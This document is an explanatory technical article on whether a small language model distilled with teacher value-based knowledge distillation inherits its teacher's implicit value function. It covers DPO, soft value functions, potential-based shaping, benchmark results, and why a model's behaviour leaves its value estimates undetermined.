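# Does a distilled language model inherit its teacher's implicit value function? Comparing value estimates on preferred responses

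## Implicit rewards, value estimates and distillation in language models

Distillation trains a small machine-learning model, the student, with help from a larger one, the teacher. Developers of language models use it to keep much of a large model's quality at a lower running cost. Many teachers have been trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to the same prompt, which makes the preferred answers more probable. A student may learn to write like such a teacher, but it is less clear whether it also acquires the teacher's way of scoring answers, including unfinished ones. Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, computed a "value" for each partial answer from the outputs of both models. Their student's values were closer to the teacher's than those of a student trained without the teacher, and they concluded that it had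 taken on the teacher's reward modelling.

Values of this kind come from reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions that earn the most reward over time. Applying them to a language model means treating writing as a series of choices.

### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) divides the computation into two parts: a neural network that turns the text so far into a list of numbers, and a matrix that turns that list into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The model draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so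 the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop as a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of step-by-step choice. The state s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action a is the next token. Choosing a in state s always leads to s with a appended, so transitions are deterministic. The policy π(a|s) is the probability that the model gives to token a in state s. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each choice, and the total reward of a response is the sum over its tokens, up to a special token that ends the text.

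Text generation is an unusually simple decision process. Each step adds exactly the chosen token to the text, whereas a robot's motor command can misfire. Because tokens are only ever added, each partial response has a single history, unlike a chess position, which can be reached by several sequences of moves. The possible responses therefore form a tree, and given the rewards, one can compute values by working backwards from the finished responses to the prompt.

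### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Preference data consist of a prompt x with two responses, the preferred one y_w and the rejected one y_l. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links such choices to hidden scores. It assumes that each response has a reward r(x, y) and that

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent probability of being preferred. The response with the higher reward is preferred with a probability of 73 per cent when the gap is 1 and 88 per cent when the gap is 2. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap.

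Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses this model in two stages. Developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, and then train the language model to earn high reward without moving far from a fixed starting point, the reference model π_ref. The quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL measures how far the policy has moved and β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

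π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward. Z(x) is the number that makes the result sum to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoided that sum by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

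The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it drops out of the gap between two responses to the same prompt. What remains contains nothing but the probabilities of two language models. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which training averages over the dataset:

Loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

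DPO trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The implicit reward of a response is β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], and the margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the implicit rewards rank the pair incorrectly.

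The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. At the start, the model equals its reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Let β be 0.1, and suppose training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 4 and lowers that of the rejected response by 6. The implicit rewards are then 0.4 and −0.6, the margin is 1, and the loss is 0.31. A model that lowered the two log-probabilities by 2 and 12 would have the same margin and the same loss. In practice, both implicit rewards fell while the margin grew when Rafailov and colleagues ran DPO in the 2024 study on a model that had first learned to imitate good answers.

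The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward splits into one term per token, β log [π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)]. The same study tested whether the individual terms are meaningful, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level post to a management post. The token terms changed mainly at the two errors. The evidence is a few examples judged by eye, but it suggests that training on preferences between whole responses can assign credit to the tokens responsible.

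### Q, V and the logits

A reward describes a single choice. The value functions of reinforcement learning describe everything that follows from it. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, define them for the entropy-regularised setting, in which a policy earns, on top of its rewards, a bonus for keeping its options open. The bonus at each state is β times the entropy of the policy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is largest when all actions are equally probable. Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s plus all the rewards and bonuses expected afterwards, provided that every later choice follows the best policy. The soft value of the state is

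V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β),

with the sum running over all actions, and the best policy is

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β).

V(s) is a softened maximum of the Q-values in state s. It approaches the largest Q as β shrinks towards zero, and at larger β it also rises with the number of good options. With β = 1, a single action with Q = 1 gives V = 1, and two such actions give V = 1.69. Kwon and colleagues therefore describe V as a soft measure of how many high-quality choices a position offers.

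Q and V also have to agree across time, a condition called the soft Bellman equation. For a language model with a reference model it reads

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′),

where s′ is the text after token a, and V is zero once the response has ended.

The theory above does not require a language model to contain a value function, but Rafailov and colleagues proved a connection in 2024. A model that samples from a softmax over its logits divided by β has exactly the form of the best policy above, with the logits as Q and β times the logarithm of the softmax's denominator as V. Because texts form a tree, every reward function corresponds to exactly one Q and vice versa, so the logits of any language model are the optimal Q for some reward function. On this account, DPO adjusts the logits until that reward function fits the human preferences.

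The theorem guarantees only that some matching reward exists, and the paper warns that this reward may be badly behaved. The policy also doesn't determine V, because adding the same amount to all the logits changes V but leaves the policy unchanged. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *ShiQ* when they tried to train language models with value-based methods. If no response earns any reward, the reference model is already the best policy, and ideally its logits would satisfy the soft Bellman equation for zero reward. They do so only if V is zero at every position, which ordinary next-token training does not require. Clavier and colleagues therefore had to correct for the reference model's own values before they could use its logits as a starting point.

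Logits can also be read as Q in models trained without DPO. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a proof that the logits of any model trained on next-token prediction are the optimal Q for a particular problem of inferring rewards from behaviour. The proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations by experts, but most text fits that description poorly.

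### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, "good", "fine" and "bad", and the text so far is "The film was". The trained model produces the logits 2, 1 and 0, the reference model produces 1, 1 and 0, and β is 1.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Reference probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| fine | 1 | 0.24 | 0.42 | −0.55 |
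| bad | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.55 |

The exponentials of the trained model's logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives the probabilities. The logarithm of the sum gives the soft value, V = log 11.11 = 2.41. As a check, exp(2 − 2.41) gives the probability of "good", 0.67. The implicit reward of "good" is 0.45, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to its reference probability.

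The soft value V depends only on the trained model and has one value for the whole position, 2.41, whichever token comes next. The implicit reward also depends on the reference model and has a separate value for each token. Changing the reference model's logits would therefore change the last two columns of the table but not V.

The two are related all the same. Combining the formula for the best policy with the soft Bellman equation gives

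β log [π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

A token's implicit reward is its underlying reward plus the change in soft value from before the token to after it. If "good" has an implicit reward of 0.45, and the soft value is 2.41 after "The film was" and 1.90 after "The film was good", then the underlying reward for "good" is 0.45 − 1.90 + 2.41 = 0.96.

The example sets β to 1 so that the logits can be read directly as Q values. Language models normally sample from a plain softmax without β, in which case Q is β times the logits, as the equations of Clavier and colleagues show. With β = 0.1, the consistent Q values would be 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and V would be 0.24. Reading the raw logits as Q and putting β = 0.1 into the formula instead gives V = 2.00, almost exactly the largest logit. It also implies a policy that picks "good" more than 99.9 per cent of the time, whereas the actual model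 picks it 67 per cent of the time. Any published soft value therefore depends on which convention the researchers followed.

### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards to guide learning can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that receives a reward of 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every move. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. One move forward and one move back now give a net reward of 1, so a rider who repeats these moves forever collects more reward than one who reaches the goal. The same problem occurred in a 1998 bicycle simulation, where the learning program steered in circles around its starting point.

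The cure is to charge for going back what one pays for going forward. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward of each move the difference

Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential-based shaping in its undiscounted form. In the bicycle problem, potentials that rise by 3 with each step towards the goal still reward progress, but a round trip again has a total reward of -2, as it did before the designer intervened. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that additions of this form never change which policies are optimal. They also proved that, unless one knows more about the decision process, any other kind of added reward may give a worse policy the highest total reward.

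In the proof, the intermediate potentials along any path cancel, so the differences add up to the potential of the last state minus that of the first. Shaping lowers both Q(s, a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so the best policy, which depends only on Q − V, stays the same. For undiscounted problems, this requires the potential to be zero at the end of the path. The condition matters for text because each finished response is a separate end state. If two finished responses have different potentials, the added reward favours one over the other.

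Under this definition, the equation linking implicit reward and soft value means that the implicit reward is the underlying reward after shaping, with V as the potential. Rafailov and colleagues used this in 2024 to show that DPO's token-level rewards lead to the same optimal policy, and to the same preferences between whole responses, as the underlying rewards.

### Distillation and KL divergence

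A student model can learn from a teacher through output matching, imitation or reward. In output matching, training brings the student's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's at each position of some text. In imitation, the teacher generates responses and the student learns to predict them, as it would with human-written text. With reward, the teacher scores text, often the student's own, and training makes high-scoring text more probable.

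Output matching needs a measure of distance between distributions, and the usual one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, write it as

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)].

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if q gives zero probability to something that has nonzero probability under p. Its value depends on the order of the arguments. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens the probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the student gives them 0.97, 0.01 and 0.02. With the teacher first (forward KL), the divergence is 1.57, because the student gives very little probability to a token that has probability 0.49 under the teacher. With the student first (reverse KL), it is only 0.62, because nearly all of the student's probability is on a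 token that is also likely under the teacher. Training on reverse KL therefore tends to concentrate the student's probability on the teacher's most probable outputs, a tendency that *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) calls mode-seeking. Both forms compare probability distributions, but a soft value is a single number, so computing a KL divergence between soft values requires some way to turn them into distributions.

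Di and colleagues connect the direction of the KL divergence to who writes the text. Imitating teacher-written responses amounts to minimising forward KL, whether the student sees only the sampled tokens or the teacher's full logits at each position. When the student writes the responses and the teacher scores them, the usual objective is reverse KL. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now use this second approach, on-policy distillation, to train frontier models, and shows that it is also a reward-based method. The reverse KL at one position is the student's average log-probability minus the teacher's, both weighted by the student's token probabilities. Minimising it therefore means maximising the teacher's average log-probability plus the student's entropy, which is entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with log π_teacher(a|s)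 as the reward for each token.

Several methods apply these ideas to preference data. Kwon and colleagues describe two. DCKD minimises the KL divergence between teacher and student on both preferred and rejected responses, and DDPO trains the student to reproduce the teacher's margin for each pair. *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (2025) derives Q and V from a teacher trained with DPO, and its method scores the student's own responses by comparing that teacher with a version that had no preference training. Kwon and colleagues' own method, teacher value-based knowledge distillation (TVKD), takes V(s) from the teacher and uses the change in V(s) between tokens as a shaping term in the student's DPO training.

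## The view that a lower divergence shows inherited reward modelling

Kwon and colleagues designed TVKD because they suspected that copying a teacher's outputs does not capture what the teacher was trained to achieve. A student that reproduces the teacher's next-token probabilities can continue the texts in its training set as the teacher would, but it may not be able to judge continuations of other texts well. They therefore used the teacher's soft values in the student's preference training, then measured how close the student's soft values had come to the teacher's.

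### The case against copying outputs

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Behaviour cloning, a simpler method, trains a model to predict the expert's action in each state without inferring a reward. *Language Model Distillation* (Yu, Li and Zhang, 2025) classed many existing distillation methods as behaviour cloning, including those that match the teacher's full output distribution. A known weakness of cloning is that errors compound. After one poor token, the student is in a state that the teacher's examples do not cover, which makes another poor token more likely, and errors can accumulate until the end of the response. A student that could estimate which states lead to good answers would have some way to recover.

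More recent theory narrows this warning. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from an earlier proof that cloning is as good as any other method, with no penalty for long sequences, if the expert is noise-free and the student can represent the expert's policy. They then work out how much data a student needs to match the noise-free policy when noise replaces the expert's choice at each step with probability η. If the student has only a fixed set of the noisy expert's responses, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with response length once noise affects about one step per response. If the student can query the noisy expert about text the student has written, the amount grows only polynomially.

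Real teachers make mistakes, and a student with an eighth of the teacher's parameters probably cannot represent it exactly, so the worry about copying still applies. However, the theory supports TVKD's motive more than its method, because Sriraman and colleagues' remedy has the student write and the noisy expert respond, whereas TVKD trains on a fixed set of human-labelled pairs and never samples from the student.

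DPO's training data record only which response won, so a pair in which the rejected answer has one wrong date counts the same as a pair in which the rejected answer is gibberish. Kwon and colleagues expect this to hurt small models most, because they have less capacity to infer the missing detail. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) similarly criticizes earlier preference distillation for comparing responses in pairs and ignoring how far apart they were. It instead represents the teacher's preferences as a probability distribution over all the possible preferences among several responses.

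An obvious way to add the missing detail is to combine DPO with a KL term that pulls the student towards the teacher's outputs. In their conference slides, Kwon and colleagues object that the two can conflict. If the teacher assigns the rejected response a fairly high probability, DPO lowers the student's probability of that response relative to the preferred one, while a KL term computed on the same text pulls the student back towards writing it. They wanted a teacher signal that would not change DPO's goal, and potential-based shaping seemed to offer one.

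### How the teacher's values enter the loss

TVKD needs a teacher already trained with DPO. For each response in the preference dataset, the researchers run the teacher over the text to compute its soft value V(s) at every position, using the teacher's logits as Q. The shaping term for a token is the change in this value, ψ(s, a) = V(s′) − V(s). It is positive when the token leads to a position where the teacher has more options, or better ones, as measured by its logits. KAIST's *Prof. Junmo Kim’s research team develops a reinforcement learning framework, ‘TVKD’*, an announcement by the university where three of the four researchers work, compares the teacher to a "private tutor" and says it learns a value function and delivers it to the student. In the paper, however, the teacher has no separate training to learn a value function, and the researchers calculate the function from the logits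 of an ordinary DPO model.

The student's reward for each token becomes r(s, a) + αψ(s, a), where α sets the strength of the teacher's influence. A student that is optimal for this combined reward has an implicit reward that contains both parts. To recover the part that the human labels are about, the teacher's part has to come off again, which is why it enters the loss with a minus sign. Write m for the ordinary DPO margin, and Ψ(y) for the sum of the shaping terms over all the tokens of response y. Then

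M = m − α[Ψ(y_w) − Ψ(y_l)], and Loss = −log σ(M).

Kwon and colleagues derive this version, which includes a reference model, in an appendix. The formula in their main text omits the reference model for simplicity. As with any potential-based shaping, the sum Ψ depends only on the start and end of the response.

Suppose the student's margin m on a pair is 1, which gives a loss of 0.31 under plain DPO. If the teacher's shaping terms favour the preferred response by 0.5 after multiplication by α, M falls to 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.47. The student then needs a margin of 1.5 to bring the loss back to 0.31. If the shaping terms favour the rejected response by the same amount, M rises to 1.5 and the loss falls to 0.20, so a margin of 0.5 would give a loss of 0.31. The binary label still determines which response should win, but the teacher's values change how large the margin should be.

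The teacher's values stay fixed during training, so they contribute no gradient. Each step raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, as in DPO, with a strength proportional to σ(−M). In the example, that factor is 0.27 for plain DPO, 0.38 when the teacher's values agree with the label and 0.18 when they disagree. This is probably what KAIST means when it says TVKD gives clear preference data more weight than ambiguous data.

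Kwon and colleagues also use the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell to argue that the added term cannot change the optimal policy. For text, this guarantee holds only if the potential is zero at the end of every response. They contrast the soft value with signals that depend on the chosen token, such as the teacher's logit or log-probability. Those signals do not cancel along a response, and adding them can change which policy is best.

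### Training setup and benchmark results

In the main experiments, the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B, with eight billion parameters, and the student was Llama-3.2-1B, with one billion. Both models first learned to imitate about 10,000 high-quality instruction-response pairs (supervised fine-tuning). The teacher then went through two epochs of DPO with β = 0.05. The preference data came from DPO-MIX-7K, a curated collection of preference pairs, and HelpSteer2, a set of answers rated for helpfulness, from which Kwon and colleagues dropped the ties. They tried six values each of α and β for TVKD and got the best results at α = 0.7 and β = 2. Training took about three hours on four consumer graphics cards.

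They compared TVKD with eleven other ways of training the student. The three most relevant here are plain DPO, which has no teacher; DCKD, which matches the teacher's outputs; and ADPA, from *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, which scores text the student wrote.

The table gives three measures for each dataset. For MT-Bench, GPT-4o-mini grades answers out of ten on a fixed set of questions. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of direct comparisons won against ADPA, also judged by GPT-4o-mini. ADPA therefore scores 50 by construction. The last measure is the average score from a separate reward model, where higher (less negative) is better.

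| Model | MT-Bench, DPO-MIX | AlpacaEval, DPO-MIX | Reward model, DPO-MIX | MT-Bench, HelpSteer2 | AlpacaEval, HelpSteer2 | Reward model, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO teacher (8B) | 5.74 | 73.12 | −0.77 | 5.63 | 72.87 | −0.88 |
| Supervised-only student | 3.56 | 43.62 | −1.55 | 3.43 | 45.49 | −1.78 |
| DPO student | 3.70 | 47.03 | −1.41 | 3.77 | 44.50 | −1.22 |
| DCKD student | 3.55 | 36.79 | −1.60 | 3.51 | 49.98 | −1.46 |
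| ADPA student | 3.73 | 50.00 | −1.21 | 3.57 | 50.00 | −1.43 |
| TVKD student | 3.97 | 52.18 | −1.15 | 3.98 | 54.85 | −1.18 |

The TVKD student is the best of the students on every measure in the table, and it also beats the eight methods the table omits. DCKD does no better than supervised fine-tuning alone on DPO-MIX, which is consistent with the criticism of copying outputs. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Kwon and colleagues reran the rival methods themselves and simplified some of them. For example, they gave ADPA only one round of student responses and did not test it with DCKD, the combination its inventors found strongest.

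TVKD also has the highest average on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, 41.6 on DPO-MIX against 35.5 for plain DPO. Most of the gap comes from one test, TruthfulQA, where the DPO student scored 0.6 and nearly every other student scored about 29. On the other five tests, TVKD averages 44.0 and plain DPO 42.5.

TVKD's advantage over plain DPO on MT-Bench was smaller with other pairs of models. It was 0.11 with a three-billion-parameter student, 0.10 with a Mistral-7B teacher and the one-billion-parameter student, and 0.01 with the same teacher and a 500-million-parameter student. However, the smallest student had the largest gain in reward-model score, from −3.03 to −1.99.

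In an experiment that bears on why TVKD works, Kwon and colleagues varied the teacher on HelpSteer2. Plain DPO, which has no teacher, scored 3.77 on MT-Bench. The student scored 3.98 with a DPO teacher, but only 3.73 with a teacher that had only supervised fine-tuning, and in that case its reward-model score was also lower than plain DPO's. This is good evidence for their reading, since the benefit disappeared when the teacher had no preference training. The result was less clear with a third teacher, the publicly released instruction-tuned model. Its student scored 3.96 on MT-Bench but had the lowest reward-model score of the three students.

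The other experiment, on DPO-MIX, replaced the soft value with different quantities taken from the teacher's outputs. Using the teacher's logit for the chosen token gave an MT-Bench score of 3.61, and using its log-probability gave 3.43, both below plain DPO. This is consistent with the argument against signals that depend on the token. Among quantities that depend only on the position, the soft value scored highest at 3.97, but the gap between the teacher's two highest probabilities scored 3.90. That gap measures how sure the teacher is of its next token, and no theory treats it as an estimate of future reward. The teacher's average logit, which differs from the soft value only by an entropy term, scored 3.45 on MT-Bench but won 49.4 per cent of direct comparisons with the standard version of TVKD. Such a large disagreement suggests a good deal of noise in either measure. The benchmark results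 therefore show that TVKD trains a better small model in this setting, but something other than the transfer of values could explain the improvement.

### The value comparison

To test for transfer more directly, Kwon and colleagues compared the models' soft values. They measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the teacher's and each student's value functions, using the questions and preferred responses from the DPO-MIX training set.

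| Model | KL divergence from the teacher's values | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| DPO teacher | 0.000 | 5.74 |
| DPO student | 1.245 | 3.70 |
| TVKD student | 1.202 | 3.97 |

The teacher's divergence is zero because the model is compared with itself. The finding is that the TVKD student's divergence is 0.043 lower than the DPO student's, or about 3.5 per cent. The researchers conclude from this that the TVKD student's value function is more similar to the teacher's, and then that TVKD "is implicitly modeling the teacher's reward modeling during training".

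The result is persuasive largely because, as they also point out, the TVKD loss contains nothing that directly models the student's value function. The teacher's soft values appear in it as fixed numbers, and training adjusts only the student's log-probabilities for whole responses, so the movement towards the teacher is a by-product. If a student were trained to reproduce its teacher's values, a match would show little beyond successful optimisation. Yu and colleagues, for instance, read Q and V from the student's own logits and put both into the training objective, so any change in those values would be a direct product of the method.

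The comparison is also close to a controlled experiment. Both students are one-billion-parameter models trained on the same pairs of responses, and the intended difference between them is the teacher's term in the loss. If the two runs matched in every other respect, that term must have caused the smaller divergence. It is unclear whether they did, because the paper reports the teacher's β and the range tried for TVKD but not the DPO student's β.

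There is also a theoretical reason to compare values. Under the equations that link DPO to soft values, the underlying reward of a token is its implicit reward minus the change in V. Two models with the same next-token probabilities could therefore imply different rewards for the same token if they differ in V. If the logits carry a meaningful V, comparing values captures a part of the reward that comparing outputs would miss. On this view, the smaller divergence is evidence about that part of the reward, which behaviour cloning neglects.

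Kwon and colleagues support the number with an example. They ran the teacher, the TVKD student and the DPO student over the same one-sentence answer to "How does photosynthesis work?" and marked the three tokens with the largest shaping terms, meaning those after which each model's soft value rose most. The teacher's were "sunlight", "chlorophyll" and "capture". The TVKD student's tokens matched these, but the DPO student's did not. They attribute this difference to the DPO student's smaller size, but the TVKD student is just as small, so the example is better evidence for the effect of the teacher's term than their explanation implies.

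The words are also sensible to mark, since a good account of photosynthesis should mention sunlight and chlorophyll. Two random choices of three words from this 18-word sentence would coincide about once in 800 tries, but language models do not choose at random. Any competent model has learned that certain words allow more continuations than others, so some overlap would be likely without any transfer. The match also comes from a single sentence, and the paper does not explain how the researchers selected it. Counting such matches over many responses, for both students, would give much stronger evidence than one picture.

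### What the paper leaves unreported

Soft values are single numbers, but a KL divergence compares distributions. Kwon and colleagues do not explain how they turned the values into distributions, and there are several ways to do it. They also do not say which direction of the divergence they computed. Without these details, nobody can tell whether 1.2 is a large divergence, or what a reduction of 0.043 would mean for the values at a typical position.

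The paper also gives too little detail about how the values were computed. The soft value depends on β, and the paper mentions 0.05 for training the teacher and a best setting of 2 for TVKD, but doesn't specify which, if either, was used in the comparison. According to one passage in the training details, the researchers stored the teacher's 50 largest probabilities at each position for distillation; according to another, they saved its logits for TVKD. Restricting the sum to 50 tokens would do little harm in itself. Yu and colleagues found that the top 50 tokens held 96 per cent of the probability in text from a three-billion-parameter model, and at β = 1 losing the other 4 per cent lowers the soft value by about 0.04. Storing probabilities instead of logits would be more serious, because the soft value depends on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax removes.

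The paper reports one figure for each student, with no repeat runs or error bars. Training the same model with different random seeds usually gives slightly different results, so the 3.5 per cent gap could be within that variation, or it could be a small but reliable difference. Three or four runs of each method would show which, and would take some hours on the researchers' hardware.

The choice of text also limits the result, because the comparison uses only preferred responses from the training set, which both students had already trained on. A student that inherited the teacher's reward modelling should also show it on text that neither student had seen, and on rejected responses, where it should reproduce the way the teacher's values ought to differ from those on preferred responses.

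Other public records of the work do not fill these gaps. The preprint by Kwon and colleagues has only one version, dated 21 September 2025, and its record does not link to any code. The slides report the benchmarks and the alternative teacher signals, but neither the slides nor KAIST's announcement includes the value comparison.

The most useful missing figures are probably those for other students. The supervised-only student is the common starting point, so its divergence would help show whether 3.5 per cent is a large difference. If that divergence were 1.25, DPO alone would have brought the student's values almost no closer to the teacher's, and TVKD would account for nearly all of the movement. If it were 2, most of the movement would have come from ordinary preference training, with a little added by the teacher's term. A figure for DCKD would bear on the original argument against copying,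 because DCKD trains the student to match the teacher's outputs on these same responses. If its values were as close to the teacher's as TVKD's, or closer, then output matching would also produce the low divergence that Kwon and colleagues offer as a sign of something more.

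## The view that a model's behaviour does not fix its value estimates

A more basic objection to treating a lower divergence as evidence of inheritance is that training a language model settles its next-token probabilities, but any set of probabilities is compatible with infinitely many sets of soft values. Two models can write the same text and rank every pair of responses the same way, yet still differ greatly on the measure that Kwon and colleagues used. A student's soft values can also move towards its teacher's without any change in what the student writes.

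### The logit offset

Write ℓ(s, a) for the logit of token a at position s, and add the same number c(s), the logit offset, to every logit there. Each exponential in the softmax grows by the factor e^c(s), and so does their sum, so the factor cancels:

exp(ℓ(s, a) + c(s)) / Σ exp(ℓ(s, a′) + c(s)) = exp(ℓ(s, a)) / Σ exp(ℓ(s, a′)).

In the soft value nothing cancels it. With the logits read as Q,

β log Σ exp((Q(s, a) + c(s))/β) = V(s) + c(s).

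The offset can differ at every position, so one can choose offsets that produce any soft values for a model with given behaviour.

Model A is the model in the earlier three-token example, where the text so far is "The film was" and β is 1. Model B's logits are 1 lower than model A's at this position and 1 higher at the next, after "The film was good". In this example, the response stops there, and the token that ends it has an implicit reward of 0.20 in both models. The underlying rewards follow from the equation that links them to implicit rewards and values.

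| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits of "good", "fine", "bad" | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Probabilities | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| V after "The film was" | 2.41 | 1.41 |
| V after "The film was good" | 1.90 | 2.90 |
| Change in V at "good" | −0.51 | +1.49 |
| Underlying reward for "good" | 0.96 | −1.04 |
| Underlying reward for ending | 2.10 | 3.10 |
| Total underlying reward | 3.06 | 2.06 |

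The soft value falls at "good" in model A and rises in model B. The underlying reward for "good" is positive in A and negative in B. Yet no test based only on what the models write, or the probabilities they give to text, could tell them apart.

Such a pair is easy to build from a real model. The model's last step multiplies a list of numbers h(s) by a matrix with one row per token. Adding the same list u to every row shifts all the logits at s by u·h(s). This shift varies by position but never affects the probabilities.

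Kwon and colleagues found that the choice of β had only a limited effect on their results, and they suggest this is because TVKD uses the change in value from one position to the next rather than the value itself. Taking differences would remove a constant offset, but if the offset varies, c(s′) − c(s) is left over. In the example, that remainder is 2, which is enough to reverse the sign of the shaping term.

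### Why preference data leave the offset free

Preference training might be expected to narrow the choice, since it is supposed to teach the model a reward. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues in 2024 shows that it doesn't. Taking logarithms in the formula for the best policy, and substituting the soft Bellman equation for Q(s, a), gives the equation that the worked example used:

β log [π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

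Now add up this equation over all the tokens of a response y to the prompt x. The intermediate values cancel, as the potentials do in shaping, and only the two ends remain:

implicit reward of y = R(y) + V(end) − V(x),

where R(y) is the total underlying reward. The value at the end is zero, because no reward can follow. The preferred and rejected responses start from the same prompt, so V(x) is the same for both, and subtracting one equation from the other leaves

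R(y_w) − R(y_l) = margin.

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on this gap, so no value estimate affects the predicted preference. In the example, model B's total is 1 lower than model A's for every response to "The film was", so the gap between any two responses is the same in both models.

The cancellation requires that both responses share a prompt and that the values at the end are zero. With two different prompts, V(x) would not drop out, which is why implicit rewards for answers to different questions are not comparable. If the values at the end were not zero, their difference would stay in the margin. The theory defines them as zero, but a network still produces logits when run on a finished response, and nothing in ordinary training makes the soft value of those logits zero.

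Adding the offset c changes the underlying reward of a token to r(s, a) + c(s) − c(s′), which is potential-based shaping with −c as the potential. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent when they differ only by such a term, and note that the free parameter in a language model's logits acts as the potential. The shifted models therefore all belong to one equivalence class, with the same policy and preferences but different Q-functions and rewards. Kwon and colleagues cite Rafailov and colleagues' paper to justify reading logits as Q-values, but that paper also explains why the reading isn't unique.

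This weakens the theoretical reason for comparing values, which was that they capture a part of the reward that comparing outputs would miss. Within an equivalence class, the outputs are identical and only the offset c(s) varies, so the offset is the part that comparing outputs misses. Preference data contain no information about this offset.

### The same result in inverse reinforcement learning

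Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour met this problem long before language models. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) traces it back to a 2002 result by the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, who studied how to infer people's preferences from a series of choices. In the modern form of the theorem, two rewards lead to the same entropy-regularised policy if and only if they differ by a shaping term. More data cannot distinguish two such rewards, because both predict the same data.

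Most versions of the theorem assume an endless process in which later rewards count for less, which describes a written answer poorly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version for processes with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. They require the potential to be zero after the last step, as the token-level theory does. Both Q and V then rise by the potential at each state, and the policy does not change. They also proved the converse, that no other change to the reward leaves the optimal policy the same in every state.

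*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from the observation that any policy is optimal for the reward log π(a|s), with all future values equal to zero. The values are zero because the exponentials of log π(a|s) are the probabilities, which sum to one, and the logarithm of one is zero. Each class therefore has a member whose future values are all zero. A model's behaviour is consistent both with elaborate expectations about later reward and with none, which makes it hard to infer foresight from it.

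To single out one reward, a researcher has to add an assumption that the behaviour can't supply. The classical choice is an anchor action, one whose reward is known in every state. Kang's example is a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, where the anchor is replacement and the cost of a new engine is given in advance. The rest then follows in three steps. The ratios between action probabilities give the differences between Q-values, the known reward gives an equation for V, and the Bellman equation gives every other reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises this to any rule that fixes the average reward in each state under some chosen distribution over actions:

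Σ μ(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s).

Here μ is the chosen distribution and g(s) is the known average. Putting all of μ on one action gives back the anchor.

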